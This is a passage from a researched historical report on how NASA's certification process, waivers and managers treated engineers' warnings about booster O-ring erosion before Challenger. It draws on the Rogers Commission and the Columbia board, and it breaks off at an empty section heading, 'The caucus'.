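# How NASA managers handled engineers' warnings before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

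## How was a shuttle flight approved, and how were Challenger and Columbia lost?

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011 to carry crews and cargo into low Earth orbit. The shuttle Challenger broke apart during its climb on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven astronauts aboard each shuttle died. Before both accidents, engineers had raised concerns about what turned out to be the cause, so investigators examined both the hardware and how managers handled warnings. Most of the record comes from two official inquiries. The Rogers Commission sent its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* to President Reagan in June 1986, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its *Report Volume I* in 2003.

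### The vehicle

The orbiter was the winged craft that carried the crew. It had no room for the liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen that its three main engines burned, so a disposable external tank held them. The tank was also the structural backbone of the assembly, and insulating foam covered it to keep heat out and ice off. A solid rocket booster on each side of the tank burned for about the first two minutes, then fell into the ocean to be recovered and reused.

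Each booster's motor had four steel segments filled with solid propellant. Workers stacked the segments at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between them field joints. At each joint, the lower rim of one segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) on top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep the burning gas off the rubber.

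According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the White House budget office capped shuttle development spending at $5.5 billion, and NASA chose solid rocket boosters largely because they cost less to develop than liquid ones, although it expected them to cost more to operate. No piloted spacecraft had used solid boosters before. NASA also accepted a design without a crew escape system because it believed the shuttle would be far safer than earlier spacecraft. Any doubt about a booster had to be raised before ignition because, as the Rogers Commission reported, the crew had no survivable way to abort while the boosters were burning.

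NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in July 1982, after four test flights. NASA meant that cargo needs now took precedence over testing the vehicle, but the Rogers Commission thought the word misleading because it suggested something close to airline routine. The Columbia board judged that the shuttle never reached the status the word implied.

NASA divided shuttle work among three centers. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter, which Rockwell built. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the main engines, the external tank and the boosters, and supervised the contractors who made them, including Martin Marietta for the tank and Morton Thiokol of Utah for the booster motors. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled the vehicle and launched it. Marshall was therefore responsible for both the booster that failed in 1986 and the tank that shed the fatal piece of foam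 in 2003.

### The two losses

Challenger lifted off on flight 51-L at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed, the lowest field joint on the right booster, was at about 28°F. When a booster ignites, the pressure inside it pushes the tang and clevis apart by a few hundredths of an inch in little more than half a second. The O-rings must spring back into shape fast enough to follow the widening gap, and cold rubber springs back slowly. A compressed ring recovers five times as readily at 75°F as at 30°F. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke at the joint from 0.678 seconds after ignition, and a flame appeared there at about 58 seconds. The escaping gas weakened or pierced the external tank, the vehicle began to break up at about 73 seconds, and forces beyond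 the orbiter's design limits tore it apart. The Commission blamed a joint design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the fit of the reused segments and the behavior of the putty.

Columbia launched from Kennedy Space Center on 16 January 2003 on mission STS-107. A piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation on the tank near the struts that held the orbiter's nose, 81.7 seconds after launch. It struck the front edge of the left wing and breached it near the eighth of the heat-resistant carbon panels that lined the edge. The orbiter could still fly, and the crew spent 16 days on their mission. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from within. The wing failed, and the orbiter broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land. The evidence for this sequence is strong because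 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reached it through five separate analyses, covering the aerodynamics, the heating, the timeline of sensor readings, the recovered debris and the launch images.

Challenger's engineers had to make their case before launch, through the process that certified a shuttle as ready to fly. Columbia's engineers began to worry about the foam strike on that flight when the shuttle was already in orbit, so they had to persuade the team running the mission.

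### How NASA certified a flight

In 1986 NASA ran the program in four tiers, which it numbered from the top down.

| Level | Who held it in January 1986 | Part in approving a flight |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jesse Moore, associate administrator for space flight, NASA headquarters | Chaired the final Flight Readiness Review |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle program manager, Johnson | Took certifications for every part of the shuttle |
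| III | Project managers at the centers; for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy at Marshall | Took the contractors' certifications and endorsed them |
| IV | Contractors; for the booster motors, Thiokol, where vice president Joseph Kilminster signed | Certified in writing that their hardware was ready |

"Flight Readiness Review" was the name for both the whole series of reviews from Level IV up to Level I and the Level I meeting that ended it, about two weeks before launch. Hardware under Marshall went through additional reviews. In an exhibit from the Commission's hearings, NASA listed seven steps: reviews by the prime contractor, the Marshall project, Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office (which Stanley Reinartz headed in 1986), the center as a whole, Level II, and Level I, and a final review the day before launch. The chair of the contractor's review had to rank at least one level above the contractor's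 project manager. Kennedy ran a parallel review of the launch facilities under its center director.

The Mission Management Team, a group of managers that Level I set up for each flight, met the day before launch. According to the Rogers Commission, this meeting, known as L-1, was for closing any open work and hearing about new problems and the weather. The team was responsible for the shuttle from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the orbiter after landing and technicians had made the vehicle safe. Officials at Levels I and II also encouraged people to report anything that came up between meetings.

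Challenger went through these reviews on schedule. Kilminster signed Thiokol's certificate on 9 January, Moore held his review on 15 January, and on 23 January Moore declared the flight ready, subject to some open items. The L-1 meeting took place on 25 January because NASA then planned to launch on the 26th. The only remaining concern at that meeting was an approaching cold front, with rain and temperatures in the mid-sixties. Bad weather, then a faulty hatch handle and crosswinds, delayed the launch to the 28th. The only formal L-1 review therefore came three days before the launch and two days before the forecast of a hard freeze caused alarm at Thiokol. The team met again on the 27th, and its members had been told to call if a problem arose, but after that a new concern would reach senior managers only if somebody reported it.

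Besides the meetings, NASA had several formal devices for marking a danger.

NASA assigned components criticality ratings based on what would happen if they failed. A Criticality 1 part had no backup, and its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A Criticality 1R part had a backup, and only the failure of both would be fatal. Marshall changed the booster joint's rating from 1R to 1 in December 1982, when its managers accepted that the second O-ring might not seal if the first leaked.

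Launch commit criteria were written limits for the countdown. Gene Thomas, the launch director at Kennedy, called them the controlling document for most launch decisions. On 27 January, NASA called off the launch attempt because the crosswind at the emergency runway exceeded the limit. The next morning, an inspection crew with an infrared thermometer measured about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The crew did not report the readings because no criterion covered the surface temperature of a booster. Thomas told the Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known what its hearings revealed about cold and the seals.

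A waiver was a signed decision to fly in spite of a requirement. Many were routine. For example, Challenger needed one on its last flight because the orbiter weighed more than the limit for an abort landing. A launch constraint was more serious. It formally barred flying until somebody had dealt with a stated problem, but managers could waive that too. Mulloy put a constraint on the boosters in July 1985, after damage to a seal, and then signed six waivers of it in a row before Challenger's last launch. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. The Commission found that no rule required every level of management to consider such constraints and waivers.

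An in-flight anomaly was a problem that a project had formally logged after a flight. The project had to review it and send it through Level II to be closed out, so people outside the project had to look at it. After the accident, Aldrich went back through the files and found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no reports of it had reached his office by that route.

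Some communication bypassed Level II. Aldrich testified that Marshall and headquarters had reviewed the booster joint in the summer of 1985 without involving him, and that Marshall's budget for new test casings went straight to headquarters. He said that if he had controlled that money, he would have seen that something was going on. The Commission concluded that NASA had formally followed its procedure for Challenger, but the several inches of paper from the readiness reviews did not mention the O-ring problem.

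### The two investigations and their evidence

Reagan set up the Rogers Commission by executive order on 3 February 1986, six days after the Challenger accident, and chose members with no connection to the mission. William P. Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired it, and its members included the physicist Richard Feynman. It held hearings from 6 February to 2 May and reported on 6 June. According to the report's preface, the commission saw its task as finding the cause and recommending ways to fly safely again, and did not review budgets or study the whole program in detail. Teams of NASA staff who had taken no part in the launch did much of the supporting technical work.

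The Commission relied heavily on testimony about the decision to launch from the people who had made it or argued against it. They were recalling events a few weeks old, in public, after seven deaths, and their accounts sometimes conflict. The Commission could compare their testimony with charts, faxes and signed certificates from the time. When Rogers asked Mulloy whom he had told about the O-ring trouble, Mulloy answered "Everyone, sir," and pointed to the readiness review record. The Commission checked and found no mention of it in the record for 51-L. Mulloy may have been thinking of earlier flights, since Aldrich's search found brief references to erosion in the reviews for two of them, and after that only remarks that it had happened again and was of no concern.

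NASA activated the Columbia Accident Investigation Board within two hours of losing the orbiter's signal, under procedures it had written after Challenger. The Board had 13 members and a staff of more than 120, with some 400 NASA engineers in support. In nearly seven months, its investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 formal interviews. The Board investigated more broadly than the Rogers Commission had, covering the shuttle's political history and NASA's budgets and management habits, and its findings gave these as much weight as the foam.

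That breadth makes the Board's work harder to check. The Board published transcripts of its public hearings, but it based part of its evaluation of shuttle safety on off-the-record statements by people in the program, because it thought this was necessary to get frank answers. Its account of the physical cause does not depend on these statements, but its account of how people at NASA behaved does to some degree, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

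Before each shuttle broke apart, engineers raised a concern about a kind of damage NASA had already seen on earlier flights. Both times, the managers responsible let the flight go on, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

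## What was known about the booster seals before January 1986, and why did flights continue?

The weakness in the booster joint dated from its design. Thiokol won the contract for the booster motors in November 1973, largely on price. NASA's evaluators ranked the company last of the four bidders on design and development. But the officials who chose Thiokol thought the technical weaknesses would be easy to correct, and they singled out its joint for praise.

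### Why the joint opened under pressure

Thiokol adapted the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, a very reliable solid rocket. In the Titan, the insulation of neighboring segments fitted tightly together and kept most of the hot gas away from a single O-ring. Thiokol put only putty in front of its O-rings, so they had to bear the pressure of the burning motor. It also added a second ring as a backup and lengthened the tang to make room for it, which made the tang bend more easily.

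Thiokol expected the joint to seal in stages. At ignition, gas would push the putty toward the primary O-ring and compress the air trapped between them. The compressed air would force the ring into the gap between the tang and clevis, sealing it. If the primary ring failed, the gas would press the secondary ring into place in the same way. Thiokol also calculated that pressure would push the tang and clevis closer together and squeeze the rings tighter.

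In 1977 Thiokol tested a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure inside a firing motor. The case held, but the tang and clevis bent apart, by as much as 0.052 inches according to Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, loosened the O-rings in the first instants after ignition, when they had to seal. Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but did not think joint rotation would cause significant problems, and planned no further tests of it.

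Marshall's engineers disagreed. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed. In the first, dated January 1978, they warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure" unless Thiokol tightened the joint with shims. In the second, a year later, they reported that the secondary ring could lose contact with its sealing surface completely. Both memos went to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor, who had also wanted the design corrected. The Rogers Commission found no reply from him, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

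NASA settled for larger O-rings and thicker shims. In 1980 a committee reviewing the shuttle before its first flight asked for full-scale firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, and for a pressure test with one O-ring removed. The program replied that the tests it had run or scheduled were enough.

### A backup that managers kept counting on

NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R in November 1980, but the engineers who wrote the entry noted that nobody could verify the backup ring's seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about this, and they changed the rating to Criticality 1 that December.

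NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so the program needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Arnold Aldrich and a colleague at Johnson later told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied that the waiver was connected to the launch and said people in the program had regarded the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

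The new rating did little to change what managers believed. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, thought the secondary ring would still seal unless the dimensions of the parts combined in the worst possible way. So did George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, and Glynn Lunney, who ran Level II in 1983. Nobody had written that exception into the official list of critical items. Thiokol and Marshall staff also kept using the old rating, "1R", on most of their problem reports, and the Rogers Commission found it still in Marshall's tracking system five weeks after the Challenger accident.

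### The damage history

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest such damage ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. The project did not mention it at the next Flight Readiness Review. Thiokol traced the damage to blow holes in the putty, narrow channels that could let a jet of gas strike one spot on the ring.

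Damage became common with the tenth flight, 41-B, in February 1984. Inspectors had found one damaged field joint across the first nine flights, but more than half of the flights from 41-B onward had erosion or blow-by in a field joint. One suspected cause was NASA's own leak check. After stacking the segments, technicians pressurized the space between the two O-rings to test them. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which blew holes in the putty. The same thing happened at the nozzle joint, where the motor met its exhaust nozzle. The share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent as the test pressure went up. Thiokol and Marshall knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted a reliable check. The pressure may not explain all of the increase, since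 NASA also changed the putty, reused more casings and ended O-ring inspections at the launch site in these years.

Flight 51-C, in January 1985, caused a more worrying kind of damage. Its O-rings were at 53°F at launch, the lowest temperature up to then. Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints, and in one of them the heat reached the secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who examined the joints, said the grease between the rings was "blackened just like coal". Gas that gets past a ring before it has sealed erodes it much faster than a jet that strikes it after sealing, which removes a limited amount of rubber. Boisjoly described the result as a race between erosion and sealing.

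Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by" and that the next flight could show the same behavior. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy had demanded a full history of the damage, and Marshall's reviewers received an 18-page briefing that mentioned the cold. By the Level I review on 21 February, the briefing had been reduced to a single chart that omitted temperature. In that chart, Marshall justified the risk partly by "redundancy", although it had removed the R, for redundant, from the joint's rating more than two years earlier.

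Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed O-ring could follow metal moving away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Since the joint finished opening in little more than half a second, even the 75°F result gave little reason to trust the secondary ring once the joint had rotated. In August 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told Marshall that he expected the secondary ring to seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, with a reduced chance up to 330 milliseconds and only a slight chance after that.

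In June 1985 Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April in mild weather. The primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, and gas had passed it and eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches. In February engineers had predicted erosion of at most 0.070 inches on the primary ring and 0.004 inches on the secondary.

### The launch constraint and the missing reports

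Mulloy imposed a launch constraint in July 1985 in response to the 51-B damage. Under a Marshall rule from 1980, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly. Mulloy told the Commission that he took the constraint to mean presenting the data at each Flight Readiness Review and checking that the latest damage lay "within our experience base". The Commission found no mention of the constraint or of his six waivers in the briefing papers for any review. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about constraints, but Marshall had not done so.

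Marshall recorded the launch constraint against the nozzle joint but not in its report on the field joint, even though the field joint had the more serious rating. In 1984 its staff had written that field joint erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", while accepting in the same entry that more erosion was possible. That is hard to reconcile with the 1980 rule, which required grounds to think the problem would not occur.

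In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although the company was still looking for a fix. When Rogers asked Russell why he had proposed this, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering, wanted long-standing problems off the list. In September 1985 Kingsbury had written to Mulloy that the seals needed "priority attention". On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, Marshall staff marked the problems closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error, that he had rejected the request, and that the launch constraint on the nozzle joint still applied. But because of the entry, quality staff did not raise the constraint in the reviews for that flight.

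Aldrich attributed the lack of anomaly reports to the booster project not classing erosion as an anomaly. The Rogers Commission, citing an interview with Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, wrote that Marshall did class it as one. On that account, Marshall did not report erosion properly to higher management, and the rules made that failure easier. A 1981 letter from Level II appeared to require projects to submit every flight anomaly for review, but the sample that came with it referred to test flights, and NASA had since declared the shuttle operational. In 1983, to streamline the system, Level II stopped requiring projects to report flight safety problems and trends. During 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent its monthly problem lists to one engineer at Johnson and to nobody in the Level II manager's office.

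### What engineers wrote in 1985

On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, and sent copies to four other managers. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* include the full text. He argued that 51-B had overturned the "mistakenly accepted position" that it was safe to fly while engineers looked for a solution. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". Thiokol had set up an unofficial team on 19 July, but it already barely existed. Boisjoly asked for an official team that would work on the seals full time, but he did not ask Thiokol to stop flights. He described his "honest and very real fear" that without such a team, they could lose a flight and the launch pad with it. His manager, Jack Kapp,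 countersigned the memo.

Thompson wrote on 22 August that the O-ring problem "has lately become acute". Because the better long-term fixes would take several years, he proposed thicker shims and a slightly fatter O-ring, which in his example nearly doubled the squeeze on the ring. He told the Commission that the fatter ring would not fit properly in the joints that Thiokol assembled at its factory, and that some people feared quality inspectors would confuse two rings of nearly the same size.

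Three days before Thompson's memo, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion so far. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and wanted joint rotation reduced as soon as possible. They also said it was "safe to continue flying existing design" if the joints passed the 200-pound leak check, were free of contamination and had enough squeeze on the rings. The Commission judged the erosion history in this briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

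The briefing suggests that Marshall did not simply withhold the joint problems from headquarters. The Commission put much of the blame on poor communication by Marshall, and according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the center, journalists and scholars have mostly relied on the Commission's evidence and repeated its interpretation. In April 1984, after 41-B, headquarters had asked for a review of the joints, and it waited about 15 months for the final answer. In July 1985 Jesse Moore, who chaired the Level I review, heard about the damage on 51-B. By his account, the project told him that a higher leak-check pressure would minimize or eliminate the erosion. Nobody told him that the higher pressure could make blow holes, or that the field joint had no reliable backup.

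Lund announced an official task force the day after the headquarters briefing. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system at Thiokol, began a report to Allan McDonald, the company's director for the motor project, with "HELP!" He wrote that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means", that only eight to ten engineers were committed to it, and that other departments were resisting. He ended with "This is a red flag." Three days later Boisjoly complained about the lack of management support. Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and he told the rest of the task force. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

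### The case for flying on

Managers justified further flights on engineering grounds, comparing the erosion they had seen, or thought possible, with the amount of damage an O-ring could suffer in laboratory tests and still seal.

| O-ring erosion or simulated damage | Inches |
|---|---|
| Deepest erosion found in a field joint | 0.053 |
| Maximum that Thiokol predicted for a field joint | 0.090 |
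| Simulated erosion with which a ring still sealed | 0.095 |
| Larger simulated loss with which a ring still sealed | 0.125 |
| Maximum predicted for the primary nozzle ring, February 1985 | 0.070 |
| Erosion found on the primary nozzle ring of 51-B | 0.171 |

Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, based on 0.125 inches compared with 0.053. The reviews that approved flights after 41-B had relied on a much smaller margin of about 5 percent, based on 0.095 inches compared with a predicted maximum of 0.090.

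Both calculations also assumed that the primary ring sealed. On 51-B it had not, and the erosion far exceeded the prediction. The Commission calculated that an error of the same proportion in a field joint would mean 0.225 inches of erosion, on a ring little more than a quarter of an inch thick. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. He replied that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start, and that the leak check, then run at 100 pounds, had missed it. The field joints already got a 200-pound check, which he believed would expose such a ring. This reasonably explained 51-B, but the field joints on 51-C had passed the 200-pound check, and gas had still blown past two of their primary rings.

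When the margin looked doubtful, managers relied on the secondary ring. Even Boisjoly, who had done the most to raise the alarm, later said that the secondary ring's ability to seal in the first 170 milliseconds was his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances, meaning conditions that earlier flights had covered. The engineers were therefore less firmly opposed to flying in 1985 than they can seem in hindsight. Most of them wanted a faster repair, and few had formally asked anyone to ground the shuttle.

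Successful flights also reassured people. Each time a damaged joint held, reviewers added the damage to what they regarded as acceptable, a habit the sociologist Diane Vaughan later named the normalization of deviance. Richard Feynman called it "a kind of Russian roulette". A flight that survived erosion was evidence that the joint could tolerate that much erosion on that day, but it did not explain what controlled the amount. The Commission concluded that neither NASA nor Thiokol had fully understood how the joint sealed, and that neither had analyzed the flight history for a link between damage and cold.

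### The flight schedule

While the engineers were looking for a fix, NASA was trying to fly more often. An early plan had called for a flight every week. In 1985 NASA managed only nine flights, but it had scheduled 15 for 1986 and still projected 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that nine flights had already strained the system and doubted that NASA could have reached 15. The two crew simulators could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had received only about 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, and technicians had taken 45 parts from other orbiters to prepare Challenger for its last flight. Some contract employees at Kennedy were working 72 hours a week or more.

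The pace of flights directly affected the O-ring reviews. When managers held the Level I review for Challenger, the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters on 19 January, four days after the review, and found erosion in another field joint and damage in both nozzle joints.

In its eighth recommendation, which NASA reprinted in its *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". It was more cautious about the effect on safety decisions, writing that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The evidence that the schedule shaped decisions about the O-rings is mostly circumstantial. It is strongest for the 1983 waiver, although witnesses disagreed about the motive for it.

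After the accident, rumors spread that the White House had pressed NASA to launch. President Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of the launch, and the crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. *Selfishness Played a Role in the Shuttle Disaster*, an April 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that NASA officials must have wanted the shuttle in orbit in time for Reagan to mention it. The people who had made the launch decision testified under oath to the Commission that nobody outside had intervened, and the Commission took sworn statements from others with smaller roles. It also investigated a rumor that the crew would speak live during the address. Everyone who would have arranged such a link denied that there had been a plan, and NASA did not schedule such conversations in the first 48 hours of a flight. The Commission concluded that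 NASA officials had made the decision without outside pressure. That answers the claim about the White House, but it does not rule out the newspaper's suggestion that officials were eager to please without being asked. The newspaper inferred that motive from the timing.

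## What happened on the night before Challenger was launched?

Lawrence Wear, who ran the booster motor project at Marshall, was the first to ask about the cold. At about 1 p.m. on 27 January 1986, soon after NASA called off that day's launch, he asked Boyd Brinton, a Thiokol manager, whether the company was worried about the low temperatures in the forecast, and what it had said about cold after flight 51-C a year earlier. Brinton telephoned Thiokol's plant in Utah, and the engineers there began to check.

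NASA did not tape its telephone conferences, so the Rogers Commission reconstructed the next 24 hours from charts, a fax, private notes and testimony. Its transcript of a session at Kennedy on 14 February records managers and engineers from NASA and Thiokol giving their accounts in the same room (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986). The commission questioned several of them again in Washington on 25 February, and the transcript of that hearing includes a long account by Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the motor project (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986). The witnesses mostly agree on the order of events but disagree about how hard NASA pushed and how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

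### The alarm in Utah

At 2 p.m. Eastern time the Mission Management Team met to decide whether to try again the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to stay in the low twenties for about 11 hours. The managers discussed how the cold would affect the launch pad's drains, emergency showers and fire suppression system, and nobody mentioned the O-rings. They decided to continue the countdown and asked everyone to call if a problem came up. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, said later that the request had covered any concern about temperature.

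Half an hour later Robert Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol engineers in Utah, including Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and Brian Russell. It lasted an hour. Ebeling recalled that they were "very adamant", because the forecast temperature was far below those for which they had data or had qualified the motor.

Ebeling then telephoned McDonald, who was in Florida as the company's senior representative for the launch. Ebeling had heard that the temperature could fall to 18°F. A colleague with McDonald got better figures from the launch center: a low of about 22°F at around 6 a.m., and 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38. McDonald passed these on and told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. McDonald wanted the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature and give their reasons, and he said that engineering, not program management, should make the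 decision.

McDonald could not reach Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, so he told Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy. Houston called Judson Lovingood in Huntsville. Lovingood, the deputy to Stanley Reinartz, who headed Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, set up a telephone conference for 5:45 p.m.

The participants in that first call had no charts, and some key people, including Mulloy and McDonald, were not on the line. Thiokol's staff thought NASA should put off the launch until noon or the afternoon. Lovingood took this as a recommendation to delay, but Reinartz heard only "some questions and issues" that the right people should look into. The group agreed to hold a second conference at 8:15 with the data and more participants.

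At about 6:30 p.m. Lovingood telephoned Reinartz and said that if Thiokol persisted, they should not launch. He suggested warning Aldrich that a recommendation to delay might be coming. He had also proposed including William Lucas, the director of Marshall, and James Kingsbury, its head of science and engineering, in the second conference. Reinartz and Mulloy visited Lucas and Kingsbury at their motel at about 7 p.m. and told them that Thiokol was worried about the seals in the cold, but Reinartz did not recall passing on Lovingood's proposal. Lucas told them to keep him informed, and neither he nor Kingsbury joined the conference.

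### Thiokol advises against launching

The second conference began at 8:45 p.m., half an hour late, because the engineers in Utah were still drawing charts and faxing them. The Rogers Commission listed 34 participants: 14 in Utah, 15 in Huntsville and five at Kennedy. The five at Kennedy were Mulloy, Reinartz, Houston, McDonald and Jack Buchanan, who managed Thiokol's launch support there. John Miller, who had signed the warnings about the joint in 1978 and 1979, took part from Huntsville.

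Boisjoly and his colleagues argued mainly that cold would slow the sealing of the joint. The leak check after assembly pushed the primary O-ring to the wrong side of its groove. At ignition the ring had to move 0.02 to 0.03 inches across the groove and then squeeze into the gap between the metal parts before the joint opened. Cold would slow every part of this, because the ring would shrink slightly, the grease around it would thicken, and the rubber would harden, from 77 on the standard hardness scale at 70°F to 96 at 10°F. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Hot gas would erode the ring while it moved. If it took too long, the joint would have opened so far that the secondary ring might not seal either.

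Thiokol calculated that the O-rings would be at about 29°F at the planned launch time, compared with 53°F on 51-C, the coldest flight until then.

Someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. He knew only that cold was "away from goodness", and he had been trying since October to get better data on how O-rings recover their shape. Another participant pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on flight 61-A in October 1985, when the rings were at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C was jet black and covered 80 degrees of the circumference in one joint and 110 in another, while 61-A had less soot, and it was paler. He took this as a sign that temperature mattered.

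Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The engineers chose that limit because it was the lowest O-ring temperature in their flight experience, not because they had calculated that the seals would fail below it. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president in Utah, later said the group had made the most conservative choice because it had run out of time to work out anything else.

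Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, the vice president who normally gave him Thiokol's recommendations, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. At that point nobody from Thiokol had spoken in favor of launching.

### What Marshall's managers said

Reinartz asked George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, for his opinion. Hardy said that he was "appalled". By his own account, he said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to the way Thiokol had interpreted some of its data. Mason remembered him saying it repeatedly, and about the recommendation itself. Witnesses from both sides confirmed that Hardy also said he would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objections, which left Thiokol free to stop it.

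Reinartz said he understood that the motor was qualified for temperatures from 40 to 90°F, which was inconsistent with a limit of 53°F. According to McDonald, someone also asked how NASA could ever fly 24 times a year from Vandenberg, the planned launch site in California, where early mornings were often around 53°F.

The best-known remark of the evening was Mulloy's "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission he might have used some of those words, but the quotation left out his argument. He said he had been arguing that NASA had no launch commit criterion for joint temperature, that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. He wanted people to consider that carefully before jumping to a conclusion. He also said he had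 met nobody outside Kennedy who had heard the words, so he doubted they had gone out over the telephone line.

In context, the remark was an argument against making a rule in a hurry, which a project manager could reasonably make. But it greatly exaggerated the delay Thiokol was asking for that night. Houston had pointed out that morning temperatures would probably be back in the fifties by Thursday, three days later.

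### Mulloy's technical case

Mulloy mainly argued that the joint would still have one working seal. NASA had accepted since 1982 that it might have to fly with only one effective ring. He reasoned that if cold kept the primary ring from sealing, the gas that got past it would press the secondary ring into place. The leak check had already pushed the secondary ring to the correct side of its groove, so it would not have to move and would seal in the first instants after ignition, before the joint opened. Thiokol's engineers partly agreed, since under normal conditions they too counted on the secondary ring in those first instants.

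Mulloy also had test results. Thiokol had twice blown cold gas at 30°F against a full-thickness O-ring in a small test rig and found no leak. In Utah it had fired four test motors with O-rings at 47 to 52°F, without blow-by. Mulloy also cited pressure tests on motor cases that used a hard O-ring to simulate a cold one. A flight at 75°F had suffered blow-by, so temperature could not fully explain it.

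Finally, he said that launching would break no rule. The only minimum temperature he recognized for the motor was an average propellant temperature of 40°F, and the propellant was forecast to average 55°F.

The test evidence was weaker than it sounded. The cold-gas rig had a fixed gap, but the engineers were worried about a gap that widened as the ring moved to fill it. Thompson said the first tests had not been sensitive enough. Thiokol later repeated them with a gas that was easier to detect and found no leaks down to about 0°F, but the gap was still fixed. McDonald had told the conference that the test firings proved little about flight motors. Workers had gone inside the test motors and filled holes in the putty by hand, which they could not do on a stacked shuttle. The test motors had also sat in a building at about 70°F until roughly six hours before firing.

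NASA had downgraded the joint to a single seal, the primary ring, because the secondary ring might not work. Mulloy was now prepared to lose the primary ring and rely on the secondary. When the astronaut Sally Ride later asked him whether the official list of critical items ruled out counting on the secondary ring, he said that it did, but that he had based his judgment on Thiokol's engineering data rather than the list. His argument required the secondary ring to seal within a fraction of a second, after hot gas had already passed the primary, in colder conditions than on any previous flight.

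### The caucus

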